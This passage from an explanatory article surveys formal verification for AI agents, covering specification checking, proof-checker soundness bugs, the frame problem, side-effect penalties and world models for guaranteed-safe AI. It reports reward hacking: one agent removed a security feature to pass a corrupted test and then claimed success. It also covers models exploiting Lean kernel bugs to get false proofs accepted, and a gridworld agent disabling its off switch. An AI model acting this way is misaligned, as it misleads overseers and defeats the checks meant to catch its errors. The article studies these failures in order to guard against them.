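One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification requires a non-empty list and an output at least as large as every number in it. The strong one also requires the output to be in the list.

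| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Strong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Allows | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Allows | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Allows | Allows |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the strong one 3/4. To score 1, the model would have to add the rule about empty lists.

On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 50% more specifications that passed verification than a model trained to imitate reference answers, and scored 26% higher on completeness, both in relative terms. The method works only for programs that always give the same output for the same input, and for specifications that a computer can run.

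SpecRL assumes the program is correct and judges specifications against it. If a sorting program always returned an empty list, SpecRL would give full marks to the specification "the output is always empty". The correct specification for sorting would fail because the program doesn't satisfy it. SpecRL is therefore useful for describing code that people already trust, but not for finding out whether the code does what they wanted.

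### Proving that a task is impossible

Sometimes a model has no honest way to succeed because its instructions contradict the tests used to judge its work. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a coding agent that was instructed to preserve a security feature, but a corrupted test could pass only if the feature was removed. The agent removed it and reported that all the tests passed.

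SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before an agent starts. One AI agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether the specification fails a test. If it does, and both translations are faithful, this establishes that

there is no program f such that f satisfies the description and f passes the tests

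If the description asks for a function that doubles a number and a test expects 7 from an input of 3, no program can meet both demands. The agent that writes the specification doesn't see the tests, because it might copy their mistakes.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 real programming tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that simply asked a language model for its opinion, taking the majority of five answers. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol:

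| Result | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the contradiction | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Found it and supplied a Lean proof | 51.1 | 0 |
| Wrongly passed the task as consistent | 8.1 | 39.8 |
| Gave no verdict | 34.9 | 0 |
| Reported a contradiction in an unaltered task | 6.0 | 2.3 |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer contradictions than the judge. With Claude Fable 5, it found 72.8% of them. Its advantage is that it rarely labelled a broken task as sound and could usually support a report with a proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer who held back both the tasks SpecGuard reported as contradictory and those it gave no verdict on would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

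The proofs are reliable only if the translations are faithful. In a manual check of 60 certified cases, 52 had faithful translations, 2 had weak ones and 6 had spurious ones. Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none came from Lean. SpecGuard reported 9 of 22 naturally occurring contradictions in public projects and proved 8 of those 9. It gave no verdict on 12 and wrongly passed 1.

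SpecGuard assumes the task description is correct and looks only for tests that contradict it. It would not flag a test that checks only for ascending order, because a correct sorting program satisfies both the description and the test. The cowbell contract would pass for the same reason.

### Auditing the submitted program

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, assume that a model will try to change the specification if this earns a reward. They therefore audit each submission, and the audit can override the verifier. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. Another looks for unchecked assumptions, added axioms and other ways of making the verifier accept something without proof.

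The reward also gives credit for incomplete proofs. A verifier breaks a specification into separate *proof obligations*, such as showing that a loop never reads past the end of an array. The basic score, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of obligations that the submission proves. Ma and colleagues fix the number of obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by setting itself trivial things to prove. The bonuses and penalties then produce this order:

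| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

An honest failure always scores at least as well as a successful trick, and giving up scores worse than an honest attempt.

For tasks where the model only has to supply the proof, Ma and colleagues add tests that check whether the model's proof is strong enough to establish intermediate facts from a reference proof. The model never sees these facts, so it can't optimise for them directly.

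On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with only a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which pairs real software issues with formal models of the required behaviour, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. But when the agent also had to repair the project itself, its repairs passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5% of cases, up from 59.6%. The proof covers the formal model, and the repair is separate code.

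The audit stops the model from tampering with the specification, but doesn't check that the specification is correct. If the training set contained the cowbell task, a program that returned 0 would earn the highest reward, because it would leave the contract intact and have a valid proof of every obligation.

### The disproof that Lean accepted

All these methods assume that the checker accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid one. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance.

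The Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the result to an error in the kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. Some definitions have parameters that their contents never use. When one such definition occurred inside another, the kernel could drop these parameters before checking them. An invalid expression in a dropped parameter could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and The Lean Language Reference dates the repaired version, 4.32.2, to the same day.

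The disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. That version had a different bug from the kernel's, which made it wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

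Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned a security mailing list about the same bug on 2 August. The warning gives the same issue number, fix and Collatz disproof as Lean's own reports, but differs on some details. Brossard wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean had listed one five days earlier. Brossard also attributed the kernel bug to a missing check on a type's name, but the postmortem describes that as the fault in nanoda.

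Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." A different kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had already led to a release on 22 July, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026). In August, the notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) listed several more, including another that affected comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) describe further exploits, some of them produced by OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught some of the false proofs but accepted another.

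In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean appearing to accept an implausibly short proof of the theorem. The kernel was sound, and the fault was in a function that handles text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

These bugs cast little doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. To trigger the Collatz bug, for example, a program had to send a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally have rejected it. An engineer at the email company would be very unlikely to do this by accident. The risk is greater when an agent supplies its own proofs, as Meijer proposes, and gains from having them accepted. Independent checkers still help, because a false proof has to get past all of them, but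 an agent can search for a proof that does.

A faulty checker is also easier to recover from than a faulty specification. Once the developers fix the checker, anyone can rerun the old proofs, and those that relied on the bug will fail. The proof that the cowbell program returns a non-negative number would still pass, because the fault is in its specification.

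## Whether all the effects of an action can be written down

The cowbell contract failed because it left out almost everything that mattered about the answer. A description of an action can fail in the same way. In 1969, the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to write down enough common sense in logic for a machine to work out the results of its actions, and found that they also had to write down what each action left unchanged.

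### Looking up a telephone number

McCarthy and Hayes used the *situation calculus*, a form of logic in which a situation is the state of the whole world at one moment and a *fluent* is a fact that may be true in one situation and false in another. In one of their examples, a person looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it. They assumed, among other things, that the person has a telephone, that the friend is at home, and that dialling the right number starts a conversation if the friend is at home. They could not prove from these premises that the two would talk, because nothing in them implied that the person still had the telephone after opening the book.

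They could add a sentence about keeping the telephone, and another about the friend staying at home. But with n actions and m fluents, they might need mn sentences like these. An agent with 20 tools in a world of 1,000 facts might need 20,000, most of them trivial, such as "sending an email does not move the printer". The *frame problem* is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

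The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs to work. When someone tries to phone a friend, for example, the page with the friend's number may be missing, someone may have inked the number out, or the friend may suddenly fall ill. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such difficulties and said they could think of as many more as they wished. They tentatively suggested writing that a call *normally* succeeds, so that a machine with no information to the contrary could conclude that the call will probably succeed. McCarthy later developed this idea into *circumscription*, a way of reasoning that assumes as few abnormalities as possible. Assuming normality is sensible when planning a phone call, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because people need the guarantee most when something abnormal happens.

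Indirect effects cause the *ramification problem*. Deleting a folder also deletes the files in it, which may stop a monthly report that reads one of them. In a standard example, a room has two air vents, and putting a box on one does little harm, but covering both makes the room stuffy. McCarthy later treated such consequences as internal events, which happen by themselves when their conditions hold. The description of moving a box then need not mention air, but somebody still has to write the rule about the vents. The company's mailing list is another example, because a server setting turns one permitted email into copies for outsiders.

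### Reiter's axiom

The best-known answer to the frame problem comes from the logician Raymond Reiter. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, called it "a simple solution (sometimes)". His *successor-state axiom*, in the form that Brachman and Levesque (2005) give in *Actions*, is:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, a is any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s.
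- F is a fluent, and x stands for the things it is about.
- P(x, a, s) is the condition under which a makes F true.
- N(x, a, s) is the condition under which a makes F false.
- ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Suppose that the only ways to affect whether a file f exists are to create it and to delete it. The axiom becomes:

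Exists(f, do(a, s)) ≡ a = create(f) ∨ (Exists(f, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f))

If `invoices.csv` exists in situation s, the axiom settles what happens to it after any action:

| Action | Did it create `invoices.csv`? | Did the file exist, and was the action something other than deleting it? | Does the file exist afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `invoices.csv` | No | No | No |
| Delete `notes.txt` | No | Yes | Yes |
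| Send an email | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows also assume that actions with different names or arguments are different actions. They don't need a separate sentence about emails and files, because *a* stands for any action. Brachman and Levesque estimate that the number of ordinary frame axioms is roughly twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, which gives 40,000 for the agent with 20 tools. Reiter's method needs one axiom for each fluent and one for each action's preconditions, a total of 1,020, plus some axioms about names.

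This saves a lot of writing but may not save much computing. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, which Reiter's axioms solve, from the *inferential* frame problem, which concerns the work of reasoning about everything that stays the same.

### The completeness assumption

The description of an action's effects does not by itself imply Reiter's axiom. "Deleting a file removes it" leaves open whether sending an email removes it too. To close the gap, Reiter's method assumes that the listed causes are the only ones. For the file, part of this assumption is:

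Exists(f, s) ∧ ¬Exists(f, do(a, s)) implies a = delete(f)

If the file was there before the action and is gone afterwards, the action must have been to delete it. This is logically the same as saying that every other action leaves an existing file in place, so Brachman and Levesque call such assumptions disguised frame axioms. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987, according to *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*. The paper's example is that if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down, which is true only if the robot never drops anything.

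The axiom therefore solves the frame problem only if somebody has listed every way the fact can change. Suppose the agent has another tool, `clean_up`, which frees disk space by removing old files, but its description doesn't mention the removal. The axiom then validly implies that `invoices.csv` survives a call to `clean_up`, even though the call deletes it. Undeclared side effects like those that Shi and colleagues found in real tools would cause the same mistake.

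The developer can repair the axiom by adding `clean_up` to N, but some causes are not actions of the agent. A colleague may delete the file, or the disk may fail. Brachman and Levesque list as one limitation of this version of the situation calculus that it does not allow for hidden outside actions. The completeness assumption requires a list of everything that anyone or anything could do to the file, so it is stronger than effect exclusivity, which requires only that the agent's own effects pass through the interface.

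But a proof needs a complete list of effects only for the facts it uses. A proof that `invoices.csv` still exists must cover every way the file can disappear, but it can ignore the printer. The company can also shorten the list by letting only one program delete invoices and by keeping a copy elsewhere. It has no similar way to control whether a colleague believes a supplier has changed banks, since a phone call or office gossip could change that belief.

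### The frame rule and the "modifies" clause

The frame problem arises in programming whenever one procedure calls another, because the caller needs to know that the called procedure will not change the rest of the caller's data. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem*, calls this one of the most vexing open problems of program verification. He proposes that a tool infer what a procedure may change from the statement of what it achieves, so that programmers do not have to list those changes separately.

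*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a general rule for this. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before command C runs, C will not cause a memory fault, and Q will be true if it finishes. The *frame rule* is:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

provided that C does not assign a new value to any variable in R. The star means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other.

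For example, let x ↦ 5 mean that the memory cell at address x holds 5, and let [x] := 7 be the command that writes 7 there. Then:

{x ↦ 5} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}

Taking y ↦ 5 as R, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 5} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 5}

The cell at y still holds 5. If the star were an ordinary "and", this could be false, because x and y might be the same address. The rule is sound because the first proof shows that the command can run safely with only the cell at x available. The command therefore cannot depend on or alter any other existing cell.

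Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used, has programmers list what a method may change in a *modifies clause*. This method adds one to the number of messages in an outbox:

```
method Send(box: Outbox)
  modifies box
  ensures box.count == old(box.count) + 1
{
  box.count := box.count + 1;
}
```

If a program has two different outboxes, `a` and `b`, and calls `Send(a)`, Dafny can conclude that `b` has not changed. Dafny would reject a body of `Send` that tried to alter `b` as well. The `modifies` clause permits changes to any field of the outbox, so if a caller relies on some other field of `a` staying the same, `Send` needs another `ensures` line to guarantee it.

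### Memory, disks and people

"Nothing else changes" is a safe conclusion in Dafny because the memory in its model is a closed world. The language defines every kind of statement that can change an object, and the verifier checks each one against the modifies clause. The completeness assumption is therefore true of the model by design. It is nearly true of real memory too, because the operating system keeps other programs out of a program's memory, but hardware allows some exceptions. On certain memory chips, for example, a program can flip bits in one row by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows.

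Now suppose `Send` really sends an email. Its body has to call code outside Dafny, and the verifier assumes that code meets its contract without checking it. The clause `modifies box` may still be correct, because the outbox is the only Dafny object that changes. The clause does not cover the recipient's inbox, the mail server's disk or the recipient's opinion of the supplier, because they are not Dafny objects.

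A developer could add an object to represent the mail server. But the real server also changes when other people send mail, even when no statement in the program runs. The developer must either assume, falsely, that the object doesn't change between calls, or let it change at any moment. The second option may still support a useful proof if the model allows everything the real server can do, but the developer can no longer conclude that yesterday's message is still there.

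Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, give agents' tools something like modifies clauses. In EffectWorld, their simulated office, each tool declares what it reads and writes. For instance, `update_event` may read and write only the calendar event whose number it receives. A program can then work out whether a call is redundant or two calls interfere.

Each tool also has a label: pure, read, write or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email as destructive because the recipients can't unread it, although the only change to the mailbox is one extra message. The list of changed resources doesn't include this reason for caution, so a person has to supply it. Training on EffectWorld raised a small model's success on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%, but the habit of asking before destructive actions carried over only partly to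 new tools. EffectWorld is a simulation, so Kovalenko and Redchych could declare every effect because they had written them all.

### Relative reachability

Another approach is to discourage side effects without listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate side effects to the frame problem and propose subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

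total reward = r − β × d(c; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the current state of the world, and b is a *baseline* state. The function d measures how far c has departed from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because it allows side effects when the task justifies them. The reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds should not justify an agent breaking a vase in its path.

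Their measure, *relative reachability*, is:

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of them. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and longer routes may give a lower value. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability over all states.

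Suppose the world consists of two files, A and B, that the agent can delete but not restore. If the number of steps needed to reach a state does not matter, the agent can at first reach all four states: both files, A only, B only, and neither. Deleting A makes two of them permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting both files leaves only one reachable state, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so it would not discourage an agent that had deleted one file from deleting the other.

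The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in *gridworlds*, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
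| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It may ignore damage that doing nothing would also cause |

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three main test worlds. The remaining problem appears in the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

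### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the reachability of states with the ability to achieve goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent doesn't pursue these, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

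New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under extra goal i if it started with action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing, R is the task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the goals are measured.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for deleting a file and has two extra goals, preparing the accounts and freeing disk space. If it does nothing, it could later earn 10 for the accounts and 4 for the disk. If it deletes the file, it could later earn 0 and 6. The penalty is the sum of the two changes, 10 + 2 = 12, and the scale is the sum of the amounts for doing nothing, 10 + 4 = 14. With λ = 0.5, the new reward for deletion is about 0.57, so the agent still gains by deleting the file. With λ = 2, the new reward is about −0.71.

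The gain in disk space counts against the agent because the formula uses absolute values. Turner and colleagues chose absolute values so that the agent would also be penalized for gaining power, for example by disabling its off switch. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model behaved well in all five test gridworlds. Relative reachability, in its earlier form with the inaction baseline, behaved well in three. It disabled the off switch, because staying on does not make any state less reachable. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and absolute values, so the comparison does not show that measuring effects by goals works better than measuring them by states.

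The experiments used 30 random goals by default, but in one world five were enough. The paper's explanation is that breaking something useful interferes with many goals at once, including the correct one that nobody has managed to specify. The method's most attractive feature is that designers don't have to anticipate each thing the agent might break, such as a vase.

### Beyond gridworlds

The exact relative reachability measure compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation at a larger scale, in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living patterns grow and die. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns that its task reward ignored.

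In a task with randomly appearing cells, the penalised agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary agent and caused 61% fewer side effects. In another task, it cut side effects by only about a quarter, and a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state worked better. When the penalty was heavy enough, the agent stopped moving.

The method has rarely been applied outside such worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents but replaces the extra goals with scores from overseers such as smaller models. The adapted penalty measures how differently the overseers rate an action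 and a cautious alternative, and that difference need not match how much the action changes the world.

### Which changes a penalty can detect

Both original penalties avoid a list of bad effects, but they still require a description of the world. In the example with two files, the penalty for deleting either one is 0.5. Suppose the description also records the wording of B, which the agent can switch among nine versions, but not the wording of A. There are now 20 states, since A is present or absent and B has one of nine wordings or is absent. The penalty for deleting A is still 10/20, or 0.5, but the penalty for deleting B is now 18/20, or 0.9. The files are the same as before, so the penalty for deleting B rose only because the description became more detailed.

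Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This would help correct such accidents, but people would again have to say which effects matter.

The SafeLife results depended on the description too. Turner and colleagues had trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the extra goal. In the task where side effects had fallen by a quarter, an agent given a random compression instead caused as many side effects as an ordinary agent.

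An effect that is missing from the description of the state may go unpenalized. If the states record only which files exist, relative reachability gives no penalty for emailing `invoices.csv` to a stranger, because every file is still there. Attainable utility preservation can penalize the leak if it makes one of the extra goals harder to achieve and the agent has learned to predict this. But if the agent observes only its own mailbox, and all its extra goals concern the mailbox, the penalty could be the same for a true email about a supplier's bank details and a false one, because each adds one sent message.

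## Whether a world model can be accurate enough for a guarantee

A side-effect penalty based on a poor description of the world gives an agent a poor incentive, but basing a proof on such a description may be worse because people will have false confidence in the result. Guaranteed safe AI therefore needs a world model accurate enough for whatever the verifier is supposed to prove. Nobody expects the model to be perfect, so the guarantee depends largely on how quickly small errors add up and whether anyone can catch them in time.

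### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone could build it. The right-hand column shows their levels applied to the email agent.

| Level | World model | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so any assumptions are hidden in the training data | The company trusts the agent's training |
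| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network predicts how staff will react to an email, and nobody can see how |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | An AI system proposes accounts of how staff handle invoices, and auditors check that it takes theirs seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Auditors check every link between an email and a payment |
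| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof from physics that the mail server's disk keeps what it receives |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Every `send_email` call has a company address in `to` |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, whose surroundings they know or control. This may be impossible for an economy or an office. The paper suggests having language models write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that includes random choices. People can read such a program, and the level it reaches depends on how thoroughly they audit it.

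Level 4 is very ambitious, and even a perfect theory of physics would still need data about the world's present state.

Level 5 is the highest level because it makes no assumptions about the world that could turn out false. A Level 5 guarantee must hold in every possible world, so it cannot cover anything that depends on how the world responds. It can cover the rule about company addresses, provided that the computer works, but not the requirement that no outsider reads the invoices, which fails if the mailing list has an outside member. Level 5 is therefore unavailable for most outcomes people care about. A system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with.

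### Sound abstractions

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model whose possible behaviours include everything the real system can do. Suppose that a tank holds 10 litres. Its inlet can add up to 1 litre per second and its drain can remove up to 1 litre per second. Once a second, a controller reads the level and shuts the inlet if the tank holds 8 litres or more. The real level can be any number, but a simplified model might have just four states:

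| State | Real level | Possible states one second later |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 4 litres | Low, Middle |
| Middle | From 4 to just under 8 litres | Low, Middle, High |
| High | From 8 to 10 litres | Middle, High |
| Overflow | Above 10 litres | Not needed |

Let a(x) be the model's state when the real level is x. The model is sound if

whenever the real tank can go from x to x′, the model allows a step from a(x) to a(x′)

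No step in the table leads to Overflow, so the model can never reach it from the other states. Every run of the real tank has a matching run in the model, so the real tank cannot overflow either. (The paper's own definition also covers systems that behave randomly.)

The model's simplicity makes it less precise. It allows the tank to go from Low to High in two seconds, although the real tank needs more than four. The model therefore can't be used to prove that a Low tank won't be High within three seconds, even though this is true. A sound abstraction may leave true statements unproved, but it doesn't allow anyone to prove false ones about safety.

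But soundness is itself a claim about the world. If somebody leaves a garden hose running into the tank, the real level can rise from High to Overflow, even though the table has no such step and the proof about the table is still valid.

### People as sets of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. A model that good would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every behaviour in the set. This abstraction is sound as long as the set includes everything the person might do.

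Allowing for several possible responses can make the agent less useful. Suppose that in the company's model, an employee who reads an email about bank details might ignore it, query it or pay at once. The verifier must then allow for an employee who pays at once every time. The agent passes only if it never sends false bank details, and since it cannot determine which bank a supplier uses, it would probably have to avoid writing about bank details. If the company removes "pay at once" from the model, the agent can write freely, but the guarantee no longer covers an employee who does pay at once.

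A driverless car has the same difficulty. If its model allows any pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment, the car has to crawl past every busy pavement. It can drive at normal speed if the model allows only sensible pedestrians, but then the proof doesn't cover a child chasing a ball into the road.

People can sometimes shrink the set by changing the world instead of the model. For example, requiring a call to the supplier before any payment to a new account rules out "pay at once".

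### How errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple example of how a guarantee would take account of it. Suppose a verifier has proved that an agent obeys its specification for n steps, according to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the agent obeys the specification in the real world with probability at least

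(1 − ε)^n

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, so the probability that it is right at both is at least (1 − ε)². The proof applies to a run of n steps if the model is right at every step, which has probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This argument needs ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that there have been no errors so far*. A limit on each step's overall chance of error is not enough. Suppose a model is certain to be wrong exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random moment. Its chance of being wrong at any particular step is 0.001, and the formula gives a 37% chance of a run without errors, but the true chance is zero. A weaker bound covers this case too:

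1 − nε

The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

| ε | Steps | (1 − ε)^n | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 99.0% | 99% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of only about 37% over 1,000 steps, or none at all under the weaker bound. An agent that sends 40 emails every working day takes about 10,000 steps a year. To be 99% sure of a year without a violation, the company needs an ε of about one in a million, and at that level the two bounds give nearly the same result.

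Both bounds can be far too pessimistic, because an error in the model need not cause harm and errors often share a cause. For example, a model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting entirely on a mistake, and otherwise be right at every step. The chance of a run without errors is then 99.9%, however long the run. A mistake about the mailing list's outside member is of this kind, since it affects either every message to the list or none.

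The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Splitting a long run into shorter ones reduces the risk only if reviewers find and correct errors in the model between runs. Otherwise, ten runs of 1,000 steps are as risky as one run of 10,000.

### Where ε could come from

The formula assumes that ε is known. Counting errors is the most obvious way to estimate it, but small values need a great deal of data. If ε were one in a million, a run of a million steps without an error would still happen 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that ε is no higher than that, the company would need about three million steps with no errors. One email agent would take 300 years to run that many. A vendor with 1,000 such agents could do it in 75 working days, but the figure would be an average over many offices, and somebody would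 have to notice every error.

Redundancy is quicker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in n² uses. Two sensors that are each wrong once in 1,000 readings would therefore both be wrong only once in a million, which is the rate the company needs, but this calculation depends on their errors being independent.

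### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. One pilot and one passenger died. The aircraft had rules for deciding whether it was on the ground, because deploying its braking devices in flight would be dangerous. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets them out:

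- The *ground spoilers*, panels that reduce the wings' lift, extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or if the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The *thrust reversers*, which direct the engines' thrust forwards, deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.

Compressing a shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The aircraft's weight soon provides this in an ordinary landing. But earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew had added about 20 knots to their speed as a precaution. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the aircraft lands faster and the wings keep holding it up. The aircraft also had a strong tailwind, and the pilot had banked right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

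| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right wheels touch down |
| 4 | 1,112 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left wheels touch down firmly enough to register |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

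For nine seconds the aircraft rolled down the runway on one set of wheels without meeting its own rules for being on the ground, and the crew could not override those rules. The wheel brakes came on about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. At its average braking, the aircraft would have needed about 310 more metres of runway to stop. It had covered that distance in less than four seconds while the left wheels were still up.

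The report describes no fault in the software, so a proof that the software followed its rules would have been valid. But the rules depended on a false assumption about the world: that an aircraft which has landed will soon have its weight on both main gears or its wheels spinning. The spoilers' two ways of detecting a landing were not independent, because the high speed kept weight off the wheels and, along with three worn tyres, helped them slide on the water.

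The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had landed with a tailwind well over the limit when they could still have gone around. It added that the design had limited their use of the brakes, and it recommended studying an emergency override. But a crew might use an override in the air. The designers had to weigh that risk against the risk of limiting the brakes on the ground, and their model didn't include a landing like this one, where the choice mattered.

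### Checking the model while the system runs

Proving in advance that a model fits every situation is usually hopeless. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks only whether the model fits the current situation. The method derives a test, called a *monitor*, from a verified model of a physical system and its controller. The monitor compares the model with sensor readings as the system runs. If the test fails, the proof no longer applies and a verified fallback takes over.

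Their example is a water tank like the one above. Let x be the present level, m the maximum level, f the flow that the controller chooses (negative for draining), and T the longest time before the controller acts again. The controller may choose any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

so that even if the flow continues for the full time T, the level stays at or below m. A proof establishes that the level always stays between 0 and m in this model.

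Suppose the sensor reads x⁺ after t seconds. The monitor has to check that some run of the model leads from x to x⁺. For the tank, this means that f was within the limits above, that t was no more than T, that x⁺ is not negative, and that

x⁺ = x + f × t

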